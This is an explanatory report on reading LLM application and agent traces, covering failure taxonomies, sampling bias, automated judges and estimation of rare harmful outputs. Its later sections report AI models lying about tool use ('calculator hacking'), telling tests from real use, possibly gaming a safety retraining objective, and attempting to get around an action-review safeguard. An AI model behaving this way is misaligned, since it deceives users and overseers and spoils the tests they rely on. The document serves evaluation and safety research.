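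## Reading the logs of language-model applications and agents

Most of the errors that ErrorMap classified came from tests with an answer key. Developers whose language-model application serves real users have no such key and often don't know what mistakes to look for, but they do have traces. A trace records one run of the application, from the user's message through every intermediate step and tool call to the final output. Many developers now read about a hundred traces to learn how their application fails. This is a good way to discover kinds of failure, but the usual rule for when to stop reading is weak, and many ways of choosing traces distort the counts of each kind of failure.

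### From notes to categories

The best-known instructions come from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI applications. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), an expert in the application's subject reads representative traces and writes a free-form note about anything that went wrong, without a preset list of categories, a step they call open coding. In the next step, axial coding, the expert groups similar notes into named categories. In skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a version of the procedure written for coding agents, the user then labels every trace against the finished categories and computes how often each failure occurs. This second pass is necessary because the user read the early traces before the later categories existed.

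The podcast How I AI gives an example from Nurture Boss, an assistant for apartment buildings. A user wrote, "Hello there. What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this for a question about special offers instead of asking what the user meant, and the misunderstanding shaped the rest of the conversation. Someone reading the log might note "guessed at an unclear question" and later put the note in the category "fails to ask for clarification". Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in a trace, since it can cause the later ones. ErrorMap's judge stops at the first major error for the same reason.

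The method comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Grounded theorists build a theory from interviews and field notes instead of testing one they already hold. They choose new cases for what they might add to the theory, without trying to draw a representative sample. This suits the discovery of categories, but it gives no basis for the percentages that developers like to calculate at the end.

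Developers have also simplified axial coding. Strauss and Juliet Corbin used it to connect concepts through their causes, conditions and consequences, according to *Grounded Theory*, a short introduction to the method. Developers mostly just group similar failures. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), one practitioner's account, leaves root causes aside, while Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*, a guide from a company that makes logging software, describes the failures in each category as sharing a root cause. Grouping notes can't establish a shared cause, because some of the assistant's failures to ask for clarification could come from a prompt that tells it always to answer, and others from text messages that arrived incomplete.

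### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar recommend reading traces until more of them stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing ones, a point grounded theorists call theoretical saturation. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) sets a minimum of 100 traces. The skills.sh instructions suggest, without citing data, that new kinds stop appearing at around 100 traces, depending on the application's complexity. According to git.cynarski.dev's *open coding*, a copy of the instructions for the trace-reading tool Phoenix, a reader can stop once the last 10 to 15 traces have only repeated known failures.

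Reading 15 traces without finding a new kind of failure is weak evidence that the unseen kinds are rare. Suppose they still make up 8% of all failures. If every trace contains one failure, the chance of reading 15 in a row with nothing new is 0.92¹⁵, or 29%. If only a third of the traces contain a failure, 15 traces include about five, and the chance rises to 66%. The reader can also stop after any trace, so a misleading run will probably turn up eventually.

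The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, gives a better test:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of failures found so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. With 100 failures and 8 kinds seen once, the chance is about 8%. This is because if we remove each failure in turn, its kind will be missing from the other 99 in exactly 8 cases, so 8 of the 100 failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

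The estimate is rough, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If f₂ is 5, the margin is 8 percentage points either way. The estimate also gives only the combined frequency of the unseen kinds. An estimate of 8% could mean that the sample missed one common kind or dozens of rare ones, and some of the rare ones could be far more serious than any found so far.

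A reader can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of failures, not the number of traces. If 100 traces contain 40 failures, with 8 kinds seen once, the estimate is 8/40, or 20%. It also depends on how finely the reader distinguishes failures. If "quotes the wrong rent" and "quotes the wrong move-in date" each occurred once, merging them into "wrong facts" leaves 6 kinds seen once and lowers the estimate to 15%, although the reader has learned nothing new about the application. A taxonomy with three very broad categories would look complete after a few traces. It makes sense to keep two failures apart if a developer would repair them differently.

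The estimate also requires a random sample, which the current version of the procedure doesn't provide. After the first 30 traces, Husain and Shankar have an AI agent search the rest for likely instances of the failures the person has described. This search is meant to return known failures, so a person reading the results may seem to reach saturation quickly. A fairer test would be to draw a fresh random batch and look for new kinds of failure in it.

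### Choosing traces that are likely to be useful

Reading traces at random is a slow way to find errors when most runs go well. The alternatives in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) include picking traces from clusters of similar ones, traces with extreme values such as very long response times, traces that a classifier flags, and traces that users complained about. Each method has a weakness. For example, a classifier tends to flag problems it can already recognise, and a slow response may be good.

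Active learning uses the labels collected so far to choose the next traces. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool in which an AI agent updates the taxonomy as a person writes notes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern, and selects what the person reads next. According to skills.sh's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026), the tool begins by clustering the data to get a varied sample. Sampling for variety is enough on its own to distort the counts. If 1,000 traces form 20 clusters and the tool takes five from each, a cluster of 10 traces makes up 5% of the sample but only 1% of all traces.

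Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, measured both the gain and the distortion from selecting runs instead of drawing them at random. They used runs from τ-bench, in which an agent with access to a shop's or airline's systems serves simulated customers. They drew one sample of 100 runs at random and another from conversations with at least ten user messages. They selected a third using simple signals that a program can detect without a language model, such as a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, an agent repeating a tool call, or a customer saying thanks. Three annotators, who didn't know which sample a run came from, judged whether each run would give a developer a plausible idea for an improvement.

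| Out of 100 runs | Random | Long conversations | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to a developer | 54 | 74 | 82 |
| Failed | 37 | 70 | 52 |

Selecting runs by signals yielded about one and a half times as many useful runs as selecting them at random. But a developer who estimated the failure rate from the signal-selected runs would get 52% instead of about 37%, and one who read only long conversations would get 70%. Estimates for individual kinds of failure are probably even less accurate, because an agent stuck in a loop sets off a signal, while a wrong answer that the customer politely accepts may even count as a sign of success. Annotators also differed in how often they called a run useful, with one applying the label to 57% of the runs and another to 74%.

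Developers can correct such distortion with inverse-probability weights if they know each trace's chance of selection. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that connects language models to their tools, oversampled imperfect runs but recorded every run's probability of selection. With active learning, these probabilities are usually unknown, and many traces may have had no chance of selection.

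The easiest remedy is to use targeted samples only to discover and define the categories, then label a separate random sample to count them. If 10 of 200 random traces show a failure to ask for clarification, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Husain and Shankar recommend including some random traces in every batch so that the reader can find failures the signals miss. The reader can also use those traces to estimate the rates if someone records which ones were chosen at random.

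### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used open coding to study multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. One agent might write a program while another tests it. The researchers started with 150 traces from five such systems, which worked mostly on programming and mathematics. They chose the systems for variety, as grounded theorists do. Six experts helped annotate the traces, which were slow to read because they averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

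Three annotators turned the notes into a taxonomy by independently labelling five traces at a time, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions. Their chance-corrected agreement eventually reached 0.88, so people can learn to apply the categories consistently. A newcomer with only the written definitions might not do as well, because these annotators had spent hours settling what the definitions meant.

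The result, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

| Group | Share of failure labels | Most common mode in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
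| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking it incorrectly (9.1%) |

These shares describe the chosen systems and tasks, and the underlying models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. On the same programming tasks, the system MetaGPT had far fewer failures in the first two groups than ChatDev, but about one and a half times as many in checking the result. Including more MetaGPT runs would therefore have changed the table even if the systems stayed the same.

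The categories also depend on which systems are studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes don't arise there, including the most common one, repeating finished steps, and some failures that do arise have no counterpart in MAST. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran their own automatic classifier on 1,022 MAST traces, and it gave 7.6% of them a label that MAST lacks, such as an invalid tool call.

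Later taxonomies are not fully independent, because they share failed runs or tasks with other studies. Barke and colleagues took 89 of their 170 failed runs from the MAST collection and another dataset, Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collected 220 failed runs of its own, but on tasks from GAIA, AssistantBench and SWE-Bench, which other researchers also use. If the same kinds of failure keep appearing, this may be partly because researchers keep giving agents the same tasks.

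Cemri and colleagues tested some of their explanations by changing one system, ChatDev, which originally solved 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. It solved 34.4% with clearer descriptions of each agent's role, and 40.6% with a workflow that required stricter confirmation of the result before finishing. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks out of 32, so the gains amount to three and five tasks. Stricter confirmation may also catch mistakes that have other causes, so the improvement doesn't prove that poor checking caused the original failures.

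Many studies of agents examine only failed runs, which makes it hard to tell harmful behaviour from harmless habits. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its taxonomy doesn't cover problems in runs that ended correctly. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which 10.7% of the successful runs involved poor working methods, such as retrying blindly or skipping checks. If blind retries are as common in successful runs as in failed ones, they probably don't explain the failures.

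### One mistake or many

In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, the agent coordinating the work wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its work on that basis. At step 51, a safety filter blocked a request, and the agent gave an answer that wasn't based on any document. A reader could count only the false assumption as a failure, or count every mistake that followed from it.

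Barke and colleagues marked every failure in a run and then identified the critical one, which is the first failure from which the agent never recovered. The table covers three of their sources. Flash is a system for handling faults in cloud services, and Magentic-One is a team of agents for general tasks on the web and in files.

| | Failed runs | All failures | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|
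| τ-bench | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Flash | 42 | 55 | 1.3 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 295 | 6.7 |

Magentic-One accounts for 35% of these runs but 73% of the failures. Run length doesn't explain the difference, because the median Magentic-One run has 33 steps and the median τ-bench run has 36. A chart of all failures would therefore mostly describe Magentic-One, whereas a chart of critical failures would give each run equal weight.

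The choice of critical failure also affects the diagnosis. In another Magentic-One run, the annotators of Who&When had blamed a mistake by the web-browsing agent. Barke and colleagues found that the system recovered from this mistake by switching to a different agent, and that the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. A developer following the annotators' diagnosis would have repaired the web browsing and probably seen the same run fail again.

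*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts every error in a trace, whereas MAST counts each failure mode at most once per run. TRAIL's four annotators found 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace, in 148 traces from agents that searched the web for answers (GAIA) or fixed software bugs (SWE-Bench). Wrong formatting and failure to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors. The researchers deliberately provoked some of these by adding rules to the bug-fixing agent's prompt, such as limits on the length of its output. The annotators also rated about 44% of errors in the broader category that includes these two types as low impact, so their large share is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

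Errors in the same run aren't independent, so 841 errors from 148 traces give less precise estimates than 841 errors from separate runs would. This dependence also affects the Good-Turing estimate, because a rare kind of failure looks common if an agent makes the same mistake six times in one run. Counting each kind at most once per run avoids this.

### Programs that read traces

Reading traces is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes for each trace and 62.5 hours in total. Deshpande and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work by asking them to locate each error in a trace and name its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for only 18% of errors in the web-search traces and 5% in the bug-fixing traces. The bug-fixing traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process.

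Those models date from early 2025. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports much better results on 117 of the web-search traces, where a panel of four language models reached an agreement of 0.73 with the human experts. But that score is only for broad areas of failure, which are much easier to identify than an error's type and exact location.

AgentRx, the tool by Barke and colleagues, first writes rules that a run should obey, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the run so far. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, one rule was that this number had to match the count in the tool's output. AgentRx checks each step against the rules and gives the violations to a model judge, here GPT-5, which identifies the critical step and the type of failure. The table shows AgentRx's best result on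 each measure.

| | Critical step, judge alone | Critical step, AgentRx | Type of failure, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 30% | 43% | 47% |
| Flash | 80% | 83% | 66% |
| Magentic-One | 33% | 36% | 46% |
| Mixed sources | 52% | 62% | 59% |

The high scores on Flash are largely due to its short runs, which have a median of three steps. On τ-bench, people attributed a third of the failed runs to missing information from the user, more than to any other cause, but a breakdown by type shows that AgentRx never identified this cause correctly. A developer relying on a chart of its labels would probably overlook the most common reason for failure. AgentRx is cheap enough to use on every run, at about $0.18 each for the simpler version, but labelling more runs doesn't compensate for its inability to recognise a type of failure.

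People don't always agree on error types either. *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), by Atla, a company that sells such tools, reports an experiment on about 50 failed τ-bench traces. Annotators agreed strongly on which steps were wrong (0.87) but hardly at all on the type of error when they had to choose from a fixed list (0.09). Agreement on type rose to 0.76 when they wrote free comments and Atla sorted these into categories afterwards. This supports writing notes before choosing categories, although sorting everyone's comments by one method may have removed some of the disagreement. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two authors using categories derived from open coding gave identical sets of labels to 144 of 154 failed runs, so detailed labelling can be consistent when annotators know the categories well.

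When Atla's judge flagged a step as wrong, people agreed 88.5% of the time but accepted its explanation only 64.3% of the time. These figures don't include errors the judge missed. In a separate test, a judge that read whole traces caught only 55% of the failed runs, and adding notes on each step raised this to 72%. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judges given the same inputs and definitions still disagreed with each other about the causes of failure.

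High scores on tests of these tools can be misleading too. Some tests insert an error into a run and ask the judge to find it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 such runs of an agent that plays text games. Finding the error should require comparing steps. For example, the agent might say a book is ready to be placed when an earlier step shows that it never found one. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found the step with the error in 56% to 59% of the runs. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, and so couldn't compare steps, found it in all 311. The inserted errors evidently differed in wording from the agent's normal text.

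Xu and Gao also trained two small language models on these labels. The models found almost every error, but they relied on an unintended cue in the test, where the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while that of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 4 and 9 points.

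On another test, which mixes inserted errors with ones agents made on their own, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Most of the natural errors came from different kinds of task than the inserted ones, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who compared only the overall scores would miss how much the two programs differ on natural errors. A better test would use a few dozen failures from the developer's own application, with the critical steps marked by people who know it.

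## Failures too rare to appear in a random sample

Even a random sample of thousands of traces is unlikely to include a very rare failure. Suppose a language-model application does something harmful once in a million requests. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including such a failure, but 100 million requests will produce about 100 of them. Even if the sample contains no failures, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million requests. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent at this scale.

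One example is enough to show that such a failure exists, so developers can look for it wherever they like. Estimating how often it will occur is harder, because they also have to know how the examples relate to everything users ask.

### Searching for failures

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, which searches for failures of text-to-image systems. Many of these systems first convert the text to an embedding with CLIP, which Domino also uses. If two descriptions have different meanings but nearly the same embedding, the system will probably produce the same image for both, and that image will be wrong for at least one of them. MultiMon can therefore look for failures without generating any images.

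MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most similarly, out of those that a second text model encodes as clearly different. GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs, for example that CLIP ignores negation or confuses "a few" with "many". Finally, GPT-4 writes new pairs from each description, and MultiMon tests the description by checking whether CLIP confuses those too.

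GPT-4 described 14 patterns from two collections of captions and wrote 82 new pairs for each pattern. CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs for 12 of the patterns, and at least three quarters for seven. Language models asked to guess CLIP's weaknesses without seeing any pairs named only two of the 14, so most of the patterns came from the data.

Two of the researchers then checked whether confused embeddings led to wrong pictures. They judged images from four generators for 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 pairs from a version that had started with random captions. They didn't know which version each pair came from. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others, so the error rate per picture for MultiMon's pairs could be as low as 40%.

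None of these figures is a failure rate in use, which depends on two things:

failure rate in use = P(request fits the pattern) × P(failure | request fits the pattern)

MultiMon provides evidence about how often a generator fails on a given type of request, but only when the requests are worded the way GPT-4 words them. It doesn't provide evidence about how often users make that type of request. Suppose a generator fails on half of all requests with a negation. The failure affects one request in 2,000 if one request in 1,000 has a negation, but only one in two million if one in a million does. MultiMon's success rate would be the same in both cases. A developer could estimate how common negations are by counting the requests that have one in a random sample of users' requests.

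Some generated inputs may never occur in use. When Tong and colleagues asked for examples about Pokémon Go, a game released after both caption collections, CLIP confused 66.9% of the new pairs. The patterns evidently hold beyond the original captions, but few users may ever request an image like the one in these examples of a Pokémon team not dominating a gym. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to methods that optimise a prompt until a model misbehaves. These methods can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss real ones by exploring the wrong kind of input.

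### Labelling the inputs most likely to fail

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) look for errors in a way that still allows an unbiased estimate of their rate. They start with a pool of unlabelled inputs from the population of interest and can label only some of them. They use a second model, the surrogate, to predict the tested model's loss on each input, then draw inputs at random, with higher probabilities for those with a larger predicted loss.

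Weights correct for this uneven selection, as they did for the flagged logs. The selection probabilities can change after every label, however, so the estimate needs a different formula:

estimate = (1/M) × Σ vₘ ℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels, and qₘ is the probability of drawing the m-th input from those left. In an error-rate estimate, ℓₘ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, the weight vₘ is 1.

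The weights become a problem when the surrogate is confidently wrong. Suppose an analyst labels 100 of 1,000 inputs.

| Chance of drawing the first input, compared with a uniform draw | Its weight | Added to the estimated error rate if it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0.19 | 0.2 points |
| The same | 1 | 1 point |
| A tenth | 9.1 | 9 points |
| A hundredth | 90 | 90 points |

An error to which the surrogate assigned a very low probability can thus add 90 percentage points to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, but most repetitions would miss that error and give an estimate slightly too low, and a few would include it and give one far too high. Kossen and colleagues prevent the worst cases by giving every input a minimum probability of selection.

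They also advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate. For an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures, selecting images by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than selecting them at random, because that uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. A group of separately trained networks was a better surrogate because it assigned lower probability to many of the wrong answers that the classifier had given with high confidence. With such groups, active testing needed about a quarter of the usual number of labels on two image datasets and about half on a harder one.

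These savings aren't enough to find a failure that occurs once in a million requests. A pool of 10,000 requests almost certainly doesn't contain one, and in a pool of many millions, the surrogate would have to flag the few requests that fail.

### Failures that depend on chance

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

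Producing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal numbers to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from that, and gave each answer this weight:

weight = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe version)

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original model gives it 0.001% of the time, the answer's weight is 0.001% divided by 10%, or 0.0001. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight across all sampled answers estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

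The method requires access to the model's parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort to half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure, but it still uses the model's internal numbers to identify those answers.

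Even an accurate estimate of how often a model fails on one request can be a poor guide to how often it fails on similar ones. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would comply with one harmful request about once in a million attempts, but with the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings 19% of the time. Developers therefore need to know how risk varies across the requests users will send, including those that no test contains.

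### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast the risk of queries they haven't tested from the riskiest ones they have. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if no failure occurs during the test, because a query with a failure probability of one in 10,000 is closer to failing than one with a probability of one in a billion. They then convert p to a score:

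ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this fraction often falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, and solving for it gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

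(The paper prints this last formula with the wrong sign for b.) Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment. They then convert the extrapolated score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

On such a line, every tenfold increase in n divides the logarithm of p by the same factor. The table shows an invented example with a factor of 1.5 and a test of 1,000 queries.

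| One query in | log₁₀ p | Exceeds a failure probability of | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | From the test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | From the test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Testing one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures. But among a million queries, the riskiest query is forecast to fail about one time in 15.

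Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. With 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For their main set of forecasts, they report 72%, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both numbers describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

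For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. None of the tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, so they don't cover going from 1,000 queries to 100 million, which is a hundred-thousandfold increase.

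### When the test and real use differ

The forecast requires the line to stay straight far beyond the test, and the test queries to include the kinds that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show what happens when either assumption fails. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Noise in the top ten scores tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.

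A kind of query that is missing from the test is more dangerous. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that often defeats a model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including such a request, but users will send about 1,000 of them in every 100 million. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its results describes only the other requests, and fitting it more carefully won't help. Jones and colleagues were unlikely to run into this problem because, for each dangerous substance, they generated all 100,000 queries by giving one language model the same instruction, so the queries varied much less than those of real users.

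Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, even though they had randomly split the prompts between test and deployment. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment only eight times the size of the test. Even when both sets come from the same population, the forecast can therefore be too low if the test is too small to include that population's rare members.

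They propose retraining the model until its risk follows the line. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. But retraining this way requires scoring a large, deployment-like set of queries, and a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They checked longer answers for this and found no leaks.

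Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts, but their test was easier. They used 30% of a set of queries to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they split the queries at random, so nearly every request in the larger part would also have had rewordings in the smaller one.

Tests can also differ from real use in ways that models can detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify whether records of its own behaviour came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records in each of six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better in conversations it classifies as tests, testing will underestimate its failure rate in real use, however many test questions there are.

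### Failure rates in real and replayed conversations

The most direct remedy is to test a new model on what users have actually written. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took random conversations with an existing ChatGPT model and replaced the last answer with one from the new model. Model judges then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of failure. After the new model's release, the same judges checked its real answers, so the researchers could see how well the test had predicted its failures. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

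The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, which the researchers forecast by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2.

| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
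| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well as the replay. The replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Williams and colleagues emphasise that the replay did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and developers don't know in advance which categories those will be.

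The replay is more clearly useful for predicting whether a failure will become more or less common. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused failures before, were right about seven. Results on these prompts also show why failures found by a search can't be used to estimate how often a failure happens in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about violence, about 1,200 times its rate in real conversations. For sexual content, it failed on 6.7%, about 60 times the real rate. None of the four models failed on the prompts about extremism, although the real rate rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

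To find the source of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The failure rates in the replay should have matched the real ones but often didn't, because the replay did not fully reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. Without this mismatch, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than flaws in the replay, at least between two similar models. Forecasts may be less accurate after a major new feature is released, since old conversations contain no requests to use it.

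The rates also apply only to some of OpenAI's users. The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that calls the models directly, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If failures are more common in long documents, for example, the rates won't show it.

Researchers outside OpenAI have to rely on public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat and found an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who chose to share them. OpenAI notes in a companion post that they may underrepresent sensitive uses and may no longer reflect how people use AI.

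Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its staff's coding tasks by having a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original run and a copy of the code. A second model that compared real and imitated runs could not tell them apart. OpenAI has used such replays for its later models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and never tried to get around a safeguard that reviews its actions. If that means zero attempts in 54,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, and higher among customers who use the model differently.

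Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures either. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

After release, a company can check far more conversations. OpenAI automatically monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and has separately used model judges to look for unexpected failures in millions of conversations. This largely removes the sampling problem but makes the judge's own errors more important. If a failure occurs once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People can read the flagged answers and discard the false alarms. But they can't find the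 failures that the judge misses by reading a random sample of unflagged answers, because the sample would need millions of answers to include even a few.
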